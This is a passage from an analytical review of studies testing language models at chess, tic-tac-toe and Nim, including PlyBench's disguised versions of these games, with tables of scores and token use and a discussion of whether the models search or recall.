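| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The November 2024 version of GPT-4o won one of 30 chess games and drew 27. A slightly earlier version had won 92% of its tic-tac-toe games against random play in tests by Carvalho and colleagues. The much higher win rate at tic-tac-toe reverses the original puzzle, but these win rates understate GPT-4o's relative skill at chess. Random moves alone often complete a line in tic-tac-toe, whereas checkmate usually takes a purposeful attack, and a player without one can keep moving pieces aimlessly until the game is drawn.

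*Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the comparison the argument needs, because the same 20 models played both games. The results are averages over three tournaments per game, in each of which every model played every other once. No model averaged more than about four draws in its 19 tic-tac-toe games, whereas most chess games ended in draws. GPT-4.1, for example, lost about nine of its 19 games at tic-tac-toe and none at chess.

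The model probably did not play chess well, even though its results look like the original contrast within a single model. Zhou and colleagues report that many of the chess draws came from repeated positions, which they take as a sign that the models could not make use of winning chances. Two weak chess players can avoid losing by moving back and forth, while a single missed block can lose a game of tic-tac-toe. The Elo ratings from these tournaments can't show whether a model is better at chess than at tic-tac-toe, because they only rank the models against each other within one game.

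The claim that general-purpose models played chess well in these years therefore rests mainly on one model and one way of presenting the game. This narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. That model played much better chess than its more capable successors, and the most obvious difference is that it received the game in the form chess players use to record it. A general search procedure should have worked as well with a drawn board or in a chat, apart from some added difficulty in reading the position.

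### Hard-to-read boards and illegal moves

A model receives a drawn grid as one string of tokens, in which squares that touch on the board may be far apart, so it can easily get the positions of the marks wrong. Topsakal and colleagues tested this directly by presenting the same games in different formats, and the format made a large difference to the results.

When given a drawn grid instead of a coordinate list at tic-tac-toe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed wins on 21% of its valid moves, up from 9%, and missed blocks on 28%, up from 20%. GPT-4 Turbo made few illegal moves at Connect Four with a list, but with a drawn grid more than half of its moves were illegal, and it was disqualified from most games. Images caused even more trouble at tic-tac-toe, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was disqualified from about half of its games.

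So the way researchers showed the board caused part of the poor play in the early tests. It cannot have caused all of it, because the 188 decisive games between models all used the coordinate list, the format that gave the least trouble. Even with a list, the model still has to work out that 1,1 and 2,2 lie on a diagonal with 3,3. Liga and Pasetto removed this step by giving their models every winning line, and the models still lost.

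Not every study separates illegal moves from bad legal ones. In their win rates, Carvalho and colleagues counted a loss the same way whether the player chose an occupied square or overlooked a threat, though their separate counts of missed wins and blocks show that both problems occurred. The coordinate-list games of Topsakal and colleagues are more informative, because only one game between two models ended in a disqualification and bad legal moves decided nearly all the others.

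In chess, by contrast, the models without reasoning lost 72% of their games by failing to follow instructions and hardly any by checkmate. These games provide very little evidence of how the models choose between legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues also found that models did worse when they could no longer ask for the list of legal moves, so even their successes do not show that a model could follow the rules of chess unaided.

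### Careless players and chess notation

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible next move in a casual game may be a mistake. Records of tic-tac-toe probably include children's games, jokes and lessons that show how to lose. A model that imitates a typical player may therefore play worse than it could. OpenAI selected games by strong players for its chess data, which would have had the opposite effect.

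Researchers tried to counter this through the prompt. Topsakal and colleagues told each model that it was an adept strategic player. Liga and Pasetto asked for the best possible move in one version, threatened to erase the model in another and insulted it in a third. The only draw on the 3×3 grid followed the request for the best move, but each model played just one game with each wording, so this could easily be chance.

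A random opponent may make a model play worse, since senseless moves make the game look like one between poor players. Kolasani and colleagues reduce this problem in their chess tests by leaving out the earlier moves, although the position can still look absurd. The most direct test of the explanation would be to change the tic-tac-toe material in the models' training data, but none of these studies did so.

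The form of the records may matter as much as their number. Standard notation records a chess game as a single line of text, so predicting the next few tokens amounts to predicting the next move. Tic-tac-toe has no notation that is as widely used. A model's training data could therefore include plenty of text about tic-tac-toe but little that trains it to continue a game.

Kolasani and colleagues tried different board formats with two reasoning models, again against random play. Counting draws as half, OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort scored more than 15 percentage points higher with either a plain-character board or FEN, a standard one-line code for chess positions, than with the usual display. It reached 95% with FEN. Grok 3 Mini, from xAI, scored about the same in every format. If familiar notation were what mattered, FEN should have clearly beaten the plain-character board for both models,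 and it did not. But these models could reason in writing, so the result may not apply to a model that simply continues a game record.

Chess and tic-tac-toe differ in the size of the game tree, the number and quality of game records, the notation, and how a game can end. No comparison between them can hold all of these fixed, so Rada and Lisý's 2026 comparison of tic-tac-toe with its number form is a better test.

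### What written reasoning changed

Carvalho and colleagues and Topsakal and colleagues let the models answer only with a move, so their results show what a model can do in the few forward passes needed to write one. Unless the models misread the board, these results are evidence against a reliable search inside the network, even a shallow one. They cannot show that the same models would have failed to search if allowed to write out their reasoning.

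The chess results of Kolasani and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning helps a great deal. The averages for reasoning models and other models are hard to compare because the groups also differ in size, age and training. Changing the effort setting of a single model gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

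| Model and effort | Blunders | Best move found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini, low | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini, high | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| o4-mini, low | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini, medium | 4.2% | 19.5% |

The same increase in effort raised o4-mini's Elo rating by about 170 points when it played a chess engine. One would expect this gain from a model that searches in writing, but also from one that uses the extra text to check where its pieces are and therefore blunders less.

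OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did best. At medium effort it beat the random player in all 30 games, so finishing a legal game was no longer a problem, at least for a model that could ask which moves were legal. Its strength was still modest. At low effort, it earned a rating of about 758 on a scale based on Chess.com, where the engine's easiest setting counts as 250. That is about 1,000 points below the informal estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although the two figures come from different opponents and methods. Newer models may well play better.

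Early reasoning models also played tic-tac-toe unreliably. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 tournaments, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost about eight of its 19 games and o4-mini lost about 13. At chess, o4-mini at high effort scored at least 90% against random play. The contrast between the two games therefore appears even in a model that could reason before it moved, but the opponents and instructions differed. Zhou and colleagues asked each player to report its emotional state with every move.

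## Tic-tac-toe disguised as number picking: nine models compared

In August 2026 Rada and Lisý had nine language models play ordinary tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions of it. This design removes nearly all the differences that complicate a comparison with chess, making the experiment the most direct test so far of whether a model's skill at a small game depends on how the game looks. They found that disguising the game barely changed most scores, and concluded that the models' mistakes come from poor reasoning when choosing a move, not from faulty memories of tic-tac-toe.

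### The design of PlyBench

Rada and Lisý built their test program, PlyBench, on OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games. On each turn, PlyBench describes the position and the legal moves in ordinary language and reads a move from the model's answer. The wording is separate from the game engine, so the researchers could rewrite the description without changing the game tree. PlyBench also covers Nim and Connect Four.

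Rada and Lisý sort the nine models into three tiers. The frontier tier consists of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Below it, the intermediate tier has Qwen 3.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the efficient tier has GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Rada and Lisý set the models to high reasoning effort. Each model played 100 games of each version against a minimax player and moved first in half of them. The minimax player chose at random among equally good moves so that the model faced a range of positions.

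The main score is per-move optimality, which leaves out positions where every move is equally good. Against a perfect opponent, at most one mistake per game can count towards this score. Tic-tac-toe is a draw under perfect play and the minimax player never makes a mistake, so a model's first mistake turns a drawn position into a lost one. Every move after that loses, so none of them are scored.

GPT-5 nano scored .880 at ordinary tic-tac-toe. The published margin of error implies about 200 graded moves, so the model made 24 mistakes. It lost 22 games and forfeited two by giving answers that PlyBench could not use, for a total of 24. The number of mistakes also matches the number of lost and forfeited games for the other eight models. A score of .880 means that GPT-5 nano failed to draw about one game in four.

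### The ordinary game

These are the results of 100 games of ordinary tic-tac-toe against the minimax player, with each model's wins in another 100 games against random play:

| Model | Drew | Lost | Forfeited | Per-move optimality | Wins against random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 22 | 2 | .880 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91 | 9 | 0 | .956 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 12 | 8 | .901 | 83 |
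| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 16 | 0 | .922 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 1 | 0 | .995 | 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90 | 10 | 0 | .949 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 4 | 0 | .981 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 93 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 9 | 0 | .957 | 92 |

All nine models played far better than the 2023 models that Liga and Pasetto tested, which lost 11 of 12 games to minimax. But only Gemini 3.1 Pro drew every game against perfect play, and GLM-5.2, a frontier model, lost as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models won about equally often against random play, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had fewer wins than Gemini 3 Flash.

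Rada and Lisý also used an opponent that chose its moves by MCTS, with a budget of 1,000 simulated games. This opponent is weaker than minimax, yet GPT-OSS 120B did worse against it, drawing 68 games and forfeiting 23. Rada and Lisý suggest that the MCTS player's occasional mistakes lead to less common positions, which would be harder for a model that relies partly on learned patterns. If so, the drop would be a sign of recall, but the evidence is thin. Random play should lead to even less common positions, and GPT-OSS 120B forfeited only seven games against a random player, although games against that player often end early. No other model had a comparable drop, and GPT-5 mini and GLM-5.2 did better against MCTS than against minimax.

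The two smaller GPT-5 models also played ordinary tic-tac-toe at lower effort settings:

| Model | Effort | Per-move optimality | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | low | .731 | 1,055 |
| GPT-5 nano | medium | .843 | 3,527 |
| GPT-5 nano | high | .880 | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini | low | .758 | 351 |
| GPT-5 mini | medium | .887 | 763 |
| GPT-5 mini | high | .922 | 1,899 |

At low effort, GPT-5 nano failed to draw about 56 games in 100, compared with 24 at high effort. This supports Rada and Lisý's view of where the mistakes come from, because the model has the same knowledge at every setting, so gaps in that knowledge can't explain mistakes that disappear when it writes more. The model may have used the extra text to search, but it could also have checked the board more carefully or recalled a useful rule that it had missed in a shorter trace. The gains also shrank as effort increased.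 Going from medium to high effort doubled GPT-5 nano's tokens but improved its results by less than four percentage points.

### The four disguises

The lightest disguise renames the markers. The second is Number Scrabble, in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and win by holding three that total 15. The third adds 5 to every number, so players pick from 6 to 14 and need three that total 30. The last retells the game as a story about crossing a river.

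Adding 5 to every number changes little for someone who works from the rules. In the position analysed earlier, A held 2 and 8 and B held 5. In the shifted game, A holds 7 and 13, B holds 10, and B still has to avoid the corners. If B takes 9, it threatens to win with 11 (10 + 9 + 11 = 30). A blocks with 11 and creates a fork, threatening to win with 12 (7 + 11 + 12 = 30) or 6 (13 + 11 + 6 = 30).

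The shift misleads a player who remembers Number Scrabble as a set of tips about particular numbers. In Number Scrabble, the right reply to an opening on 5 is an even number, because the even numbers are the corners. In the shifted game the corners are 7, 9, 11 and 13, so every even reply to an opening on 10 loses against perfect play.

Per-move optimality in the five versions was as follows:

| Model | Ordinary | Renamed markers | Sum to 15 | Shifted by 5 | Story |
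|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | .880 | .871 | .888 | .785 | .844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | .956 | .950 | .991 | .991 | .703 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .901 | .887 | .901 | .779 | .835 |
| GPT-5 mini | .922 | .923 | .967 | .971 | .953 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .995 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .995 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 | .949 | .956 | 1.00 | .986 | .721 |
| GPT-5.4 | .981 | .971 | 1.00 | .995 | .991 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
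| GLM-5.2 | .957 | .982 | 1.00 | .937 | .959 |

In 31 of the table's 36 comparisons between a disguised version and the ordinary game, the model's score rose, stayed the same or fell by less than five percentage points. Scores fell by five percentage points or more for GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS 120B in the shifted game, and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in the story.

None of the nine models did worse at Number Scrabble than at ordinary tic-tac-toe, and seven did better. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model plays well only because it has memorised boards of Xs and Os. Such a model should have done much worse at Number Scrabble, which has no board.

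### Better play with numbers than on a board

The improvement is surprising because Zhang's students found the number version at least as hard as any other. Rada and Lisý attribute it to the fame of the magic square, which probably appears many times in the models' training data. Even *The Classification of Magic SET Squares* (2020), a mathematics paper about the card game SET, explains the square's link to tic-tac-toe in passing.

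The number game's link to tic-tac-toe is famous, which can explain why a model doesn't play worse at the number game, because a model that knows the link can translate the numbers into squares. It is less clear why translating would make it play better than at tic-tac-toe itself. A model that translated and then played from memory would have the same gaps in its memory, plus a chance of translating wrongly. For the link's fame to explain an improvement, the model would have to know something extra about the number game, or the magic square would have to help it reason.

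The models also wrote more per move in the number game. GPT-5.4 used 1,809 tokens per move, compared with 807 in ordinary tic-tac-toe, and its mistakes fell from four in 100 games to none. Models that wrote more also played better in the ordinary game, so an unfamiliar description might improve play by prompting longer reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3.5 went from ten mistakes to none with only 19% more tokens.

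Numbers may also be easier for a language model to handle than a grid. To find a winning move, the model adds two of its numbers, subtracts the sum from 15 and checks whether that number is still available. In tic-tac-toe it has to keep track of which squares line up, which earlier models often got wrong. People find the sums hard because they have to hold them in their heads, but a model can write them down.

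The shifted game helps separate these explanations because it uses the same kind of arithmetic but is much less famous. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 mini kept all of their improvement when the numbers changed, and Qwen 3.5 kept most of it. For these three, easier checking or longer reasoning seems a better explanation than familiarity. GLM-5.2 made no mistakes at Number Scrabble but about 12 in the shifted game, as one would expect if familiarity had helped it.

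### What went wrong in the story

Although the game tree had not changed, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score fell from .956 to .703 in the story, and Qwen 3.5's from .949 to .721. In terms of games, Flash Lite failed to draw about 57 in 100, up from nine, and Qwen 3.5 about 56, up from ten.

The same two models played the shifted number game almost perfectly, so they can cope with an unfamiliar description if it offers a simple way to check for a win. GPT-5 nano, however, did worse in the shifted game than in the story. A loss of some general ability to search should have affected play in both disguises, so each model more likely has trouble with a particular form of the game.

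Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 may have misread who held what in the story, or failed to see which choices combine to win. In that case they might have searched properly from a wrong picture of the position. They may instead have understood the position but been unable to work through a sequence of moves in the story's terms, much as the people who solved Monster Change problems could not plan until they had mastered the rules. Or they may have failed to recognise tic-tac-toe and so had no remembered strategy to use. The scores do not show which explanation is right, or how many of the mistakes were poor moves rather than unusable answers.

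Researchers could narrow down the cause of the losses by asking the model before each move which choices would win immediately for either side. If Flash Lite answered correctly and still lost, the cause was its choice of moves rather than a misreading of the position.

### How often the models named the game

Rada and Lisý searched the summaries of the models' reasoning for explicit mentions of tic-tac-toe. With roughly 400 moves per model and disguise, they found it in these shares:

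| Model | Renamed markers | Sum to 15 | Shifted by 5 | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83% | 93% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 92% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94% | 95% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 59% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 83% | 41% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 58% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 99% | 83% | 98% |
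| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 91% | 28% | 76% |

Adding 5 to the numbers made most models mention tic-tac-toe much less often, while most scores stayed high. In the clearest case, Flash Lite named the game in only 26% of its traces but made about two mistakes in 100 games. Rada and Lisý take this as evidence that a model can play well without recognising the original game, and therefore that it reasons about the current position.

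The table shows that models don't always name a game they recognise. GPT-5 mini named tic-tac-toe in 36% of its traces when only the markers had new names, and in 86% when the game was a story about a river. The story is unlikely to have been easier to recognise. The model probably mentions tic-tac-toe when it needs to translate the description, and simply plays when the description is already close enough. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The counts are therefore lower bounds on how often models recognised the game, and these cases suggest that the true rates may be far higher.

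A model could also draw on its memory without thinking of tic-tac-toe. It could subtract 5 from each number, recognise Number Scrabble or the magic square, and recall that the middle number is the most useful. A search for the words "tic-tac-toe" would miss this.

In the story, models that recognized the game more often also tended to play better. The three that named it least often, Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-5 nano, were among the four that played worst. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between naming the game and playing well is about 0.75 in the story (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly), but only about 0.2 in the shifted game. By Rada and Lisý's own test of whether play gets worse as recognition becomes rarer, the results from the shifted game support their conclusion, but those from the story do not.

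Nine models are too few for a correlation between recognising the game and playing it well to be strong evidence, and a third factor could explain it. A model that misunderstands the story will both fail to recognise the game and play it badly. A more informative test would compare the same model's moves in matching positions when its trace names tic-tac-toe and when it does not. If Flash Lite drew its story games whenever it named tic-tac-toe and lost them otherwise, recognition would matter a great deal. Even then, the familiar board might have helped it search rather than recall moves.

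### The cost of the disguises

Scores alone hide much of the effect of the disguises, because the models wrote far more to get them. These are average tokens per move:

| Model | Ordinary | Sum to 15 | Shifted by 5 | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7,248 | 10,564 | 12,828 | 15,518 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2,245 | 4,530 | 5,767 | 8,825 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4,220 | 6,148 | 9,446 | 6,484 |
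| GPT-5 mini | 1,899 | 3,623 | 4,625 | 5,462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,069 | 6,826 | 8,880 | 11,962 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2,471 | 2,944 | 4,128 | 4,923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 807 | 1,809 | 1,755 | 3,588 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 876 | 1,484 | 1,820 | 2,172 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3,772 | 5,473 | 12,328 | 13,868 |

Renaming the markers increased token use by 3% to 11%. The story multiplied it by 1.5 to 4.4, with the largest increase for GPT-5.4. With the story, GLM-5.2 went from about 3,800 tokens to about 13,900, and its score did not change.

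Rada and Lisý think that the models spend the extra tokens translating the description into something they can play. The token totals don't reveal whether a model then searches or recalls, but GLM-5.2 seems to have had to work things out unless it recognized the game and could take a shortcut. The sums are only slightly harder in the number game with larger numbers, yet GLM-5.2 used more than twice as many tokens there, named tic-tac-toe in 28% of traces instead of 91%, and began to make mistakes. GPT-5.4 used about the same number of tokens in both number games.

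Writing more was not always enough for a model to play well. Flash Lite wrote nearly four times as much per move in the story as in the ordinary game and still failed to draw more than half of its games.

### Repeated positions and margins of error

For each score, Rada and Lisý give a 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion. This is a sensible choice for a few hundred right-or-wrong results. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), Wilson intervals stayed accurate on small samples where the usual formula gave margins that were too narrow. But Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci* that Wilson intervals assume the results are independent.

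The graded moves in PlyBench are not independent, because many come from the same few positions. In 50 of the 100 games, the minimax player moves first and picks one of the nine openings at random, since all are equally good. The model's reply is always graded, because every opening has at least one losing reply. So about a quarter of the roughly 200 graded moves are replies to just nine positions, or three if we ignore rotations and reflections. A player can get all 50 right by remembering to take the centre, or a corner if the centre is taken.

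Asking a model about the same position again adds less information than asking about a new one, particularly if the model tends to repeat itself. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* reports eight answers to each of 200 positions per game from versions of a small Qwen model. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the model's moves varied less when it reasoned first, and in the other three they hardly varied with or without reasoning. If the models in PlyBench behave similarly, asking about a position five times may add little information over asking once.

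The size of the error this causes is uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions, and found increases of between 10% and just over 200% on three language tests. How the main results would hold up depends on how large the correction should be:

| Change from the ordinary game | Largest increase in the standard error that leaves it significant at the 5% level |
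|---|---|
| Flash Lite in the story, .956 to .703 | about 250% |
| Qwen 3.5 in the story, .949 to .721 | about 230% |
| GPT-OSS 120B in the shifted game, .901 to .779 | about 70% |
| GPT-5 nano in the shifted game, .880 to .785 | about 25% |
| GLM-5.2 in the shifted game, .957 to .937 | not significant to begin with |

The collapses in the story are therefore unlikely to be chance, even under a severe correction. Rada and Lisý list GLM-5.2 among the models that did worse with the shifted numbers, but a change from nine mistakes to about 12 could easily be chance. Repetition also makes it harder to show that two scores are the same. A model's true score could differ by several points between two versions without the test detecting it, which matters for a conclusion that depends on scores staying the same.

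### Do the mistakes come from reasoning at the moment of choice?

Rada and Lisý reason that if the models' mistakes came from recalling tic-tac-toe wrongly, disguising the game should change how often they occur. Because it mostly doesn't, they conclude that the fault lies in how the models work out a move. In their abstract they are more cautious, saying only that recall doesn't fully explain the gap to perfect play.

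The cautious claim is well supported. The stronger one is flawed, because a model that recognizes the disguised game can apply the same false memories to it. Suppose a model wrongly remembers that corners are always better than edges. It translates the numbers into squares, takes a corner when its opponent holds two opposite ones, and loses to a fork, as it does in ordinary tic-tac-toe. It gets the same score in both games even though its mistake comes from memory each time.

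A researcher could tell why a model makes mistakes by checking whether it fails in matching positions of each version. Random calculation errors would be scattered across positions. A false belief about corners would cause the same mistake in every version, while a search that stops too early would fail in positions where the threat is a few moves away.

The strongest models' results provide little evidence on this question. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in 500 games, so there are none to analyse. Its results are good evidence against recall tied to Xs and Os, but perfect play doesn't require search either. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a small network that never loses at tic-tac-toe. It combines a few tactical rules with 80 stored exceptions, which cover 1.8% of the 4,520 unfinished positions. A language model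 that could translate the story into tic-tac-toe would need no more than that to play perfectly. All nine models also predate the newest ones, which would probably score close to the maximum too, leaving even less to analyse.

In a further experiment, Rada and Lisý let GPT-5 nano, at medium effort, use memory as well as reasoning by giving it a store of its own past moves at ordinary tic-tac-toe. After each game, a system called REAPER wrote a comment on every move, and after every 20 games it condensed the comments into a short list of general rules. On each turn, GPT-5 nano saw the rules and the most similar past positions. With REAPER, GPT-5 nano ended up drawing 87% of its games against minimax, compared with 82% for a simpler system that stored moves without comments or rules. It also wrote less per move than it did without any memory.

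So better knowledge reduced the mistakes that Rada and Lisý blame on reasoning, while the model reasoned less. "Poor reasoning at the moment of choice" may therefore partly be a lack of useful knowledge, which disguising the game would not reveal. This doesn't refute their explanation, since good rules can either guide a search or replace it.

REAPER's recall of stored moves also depends on surface form. It finds past positions by comparing their descriptions, so it can miss an identical position described in different words. Rada and Lisý tried to fix this by having a model first describe each position in plain language. The draw rate fell because descriptions of the same position varied too much for the system to match them reliably.

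A test could also use a game that resembles tic-tac-toe without being isomorphic to it, so that treating it as tic-tac-toe would hurt a model's play. *The Classification of Magic SET Squares* describes a suitable game, in which the "broken" diagonals also count as winning lines. One of these runs through the top-middle, right-middle and bottom-left squares. The additions make 12 lines instead of eight and rule out a draw. A model that reasoned from the stated rules would look for threats along all 12 lines, while one that translated the game into tic-tac-toe and played from memory would overlook the four new ones.

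## The same test on Nim, on rules written in logic, and across languages

Unlike tic-tac-toe, Nim has a simple formula that gives the best move without looking ahead. Rada and Lisý had the same nine models play ordinary Nim and three disguised versions of it, which shows how a disguise affects play when no search is needed. Two other studies from 2026 also keep a game fixed while changing its description. One renames the terms in the formal rules of 35 games, and the other has models play the same games in eight languages.

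### How to win at Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more stones from any one of several piles. In the usual version, whoever takes the last stone wins. Rada and Lisý used the misère version, in which whoever takes the last stone loses, and started every game with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

The winning strategy in both versions uses the Nim-sum, the bitwise exclusive-or of the pile sizes. When the sizes are written in binary, one under another, the Nim-sum has a 1 in every column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 in every other column.

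| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who has to move when the Nim-sum is zero is losing, apart from an exception at the end of the misère game. Every move changes at least one binary digit in exactly one pile, so it leaves some column with an odd number of 1s. The opponent can always make every column even again by finding the leftmost odd column, choosing a pile with a 1 in it, and flipping that pile's digit in every odd column. This makes the pile smaller, as the rules require, because the leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0. Piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 have a Nim-sum of zero, so the first player loses against perfect play.

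Suppose the first player cuts the 7 to 5, leaving 1, 3, 5 and 5. The two 5s cancel out, and 1 and 3 differ only in the twos column, so the Nim-sum is 2. Only the pile of 3 has a 1 in that column, and changing that 1 to 0 turns the 3 into 1. Of the 14 legal replies, only cutting the 3 to 1 wins, because it leaves 1, 1, 5 and 5, which has a Nim-sum of zero.

The misère rule matters only near the end. If the first player now removes one of the piles of 5, the piles are 1, 1 and 5. In the usual version, the second player should take the whole 5, leaving two single stones, and will then take the last one. In the misère version that would lose, so the second player should instead cut the 5 to 1, leaving three single stones, so the first player has to take the last. In general, a misère player aims for a Nim-sum of zero until a move would leave only single stones, and then leaves an odd number of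 them.

This calculation counts as a heuristic because it examines no continuations, although it never fails. Nim therefore tests whether a model finds the right formula and applies it correctly. Perfect play doesn't show that the model used the formula, because the game is also easy to search, with only 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 possible combinations of pile sizes.

### Dimming bulbs, adding stones and escaping across a grid

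In the first disguise, the piles become four light bulbs. Players dim one bulb at a time, and whoever switches off the last light loses. In the second, players add stones to piles until each reaches a fixed target, and whoever completes the last pile loses. The third is a story in which four characters, one in each row of a grid, flee a danger on the left. Players move one character at a time towards the right edge, and whoever helps the last one escape loses.

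The bulbs and the story did little harm. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 made no graded mistakes in either, and GPT-OSS 120B scored .968 with the bulbs and .994 in the story, compared with .980 in ordinary Nim. Adding stones caused more trouble. These are the results against the perfect player, with the share of reasoning summaries that named Nim in the adding version:

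| Model | Optimality, ordinary | Optimality, adding | Named Nim, adding | Tokens per move, ordinary | Tokens per move, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | .955 | .979 | 96% | 11,663 | 10,457 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | .954 | 94% | 4,804 | 5,652 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .980 | .917 | 96% | 4,863 | 4,123 |
| GPT-5 mini | .993 | .961 | 89% | 3,070 | 2,943 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% | 6,694 | 6,060 |
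| Qwen 3.5 | 1.00 | .994 | 99% | 3,213 | 3,893 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76% | 2,026 | 2,287 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% | 707 | 1,344 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.00 | .992 | 71% | 5,234 | 6,045 |

The differences look larger when counted in games. Only the 50 games in which the model moved second count towards its score, because the first player always loses to a perfect opponent. As in tic-tac-toe, a model can make at most one graded mistake per game. GPT-OSS 120B lost three of those 50 games in ordinary Nim and, judging by the published margins of error, made about 11 mistakes in the adding version. By the same estimate, Flash Lite went from no mistakes to about seven and GPT-5 mini from one to about six, while GPT-5 nano improved from six to about three. Flash Lite's decline is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-5 mini's could be, especially since the perfect player has only 16 opening moves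 and the same positions must have come up repeatedly.

The three models that got worse nearly always named Nim, so they had recognised the game. More likely, they applied the formula to the wrong numbers. In the adding version, the formula applies to the gaps, meaning the number of stones each pile still needs to reach its target. Suppose the piles start empty, with targets of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the opponent adds two stones to the last pile. The gaps are now 1, 3, 5 and 5, as in the earlier example, and the right reply is to add two stones to the second pile. A player who looked only at the stones in the piles could think that adding two to the third pile works just as well, since it leaves two equal piles of 2. But the gaps would then be 1, 3, 3 and 5, which have a Nim-sum of 4, and the player would lose.

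The same three models also wrote less per move in the adding version than with the bulbs or in the story. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 4,123 tokens in the adding version and 6,075 with the bulbs. Because the adding version is described in terms of stones and piles, the models may have treated it as ordinary Nim and translated it less carefully. A breakdown of the mistakes by position would show whether they fit this explanation, but Rada and Lisý don't give one.

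Rada and Lisý instead point to GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, which named Nim least often in the adding version but still played almost perfectly. They take this as a sign of reasoning rather than recall, but the argument has the same weakness here as for tic-tac-toe.

### Is the formula all the models used?

The models made fewer mistakes at Nim than at tic-tac-toe, which Rada and Lisý attribute to the Nim-sum formula. But the models may not have relied on the formula alone. Calculating a Nim-sum of four small numbers takes only a few lines, yet eight of the nine models wrote more per move at ordinary Nim than at ordinary tic-tac-toe. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.4, which suggests to Rada and Lisý that it calculated the Nim-sum more directly.

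The other models may have checked the result by following continuations, or reasoned about the misère rule. They may also have used many tokens searching for winning moves in losing positions, where none exist. Half of the games against the perfect player began with the model in such a position.

Games against weaker opponents hint at something beyond the formula. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.4 had made a mistake against perfect play, but Gemini beat the MCTS player in all 100 games, including the 50 it began from a losing position, while GPT-5.4 won 86. When every move loses, the formula doesn't identify which one is most likely to lead the opponent into a mistake. The difference may therefore come from how the two models play when losing, or from mistakes in positions that the perfect player never allows.

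Setting problems for an opponent doesn't always involve looking ahead. For example, a player who always removes a single stone keeps the game long and gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. GPT-5 mini lost 12 of its 100 games against random play. It would be useful to know whether it missed winning moves in those games or shortened them by taking large piles when it was behind.

Forbidding players to take exactly two stones would more cleanly distinguish search from use of the formula. The winning reply in the earlier example would be illegal, and the Nim-sum of the pile sizes would no longer determine who is winning. A model that searched from the rules could adapt, but one that relied on the usual formula would make predictable mistakes.

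### Thirty-five games in a logical language

Before a player can search, it has to know which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested this ability separately in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave models the rules of 35 games in the Game Description Language, the logical language that general game players read, and checked the models' answers against an exact simulator.

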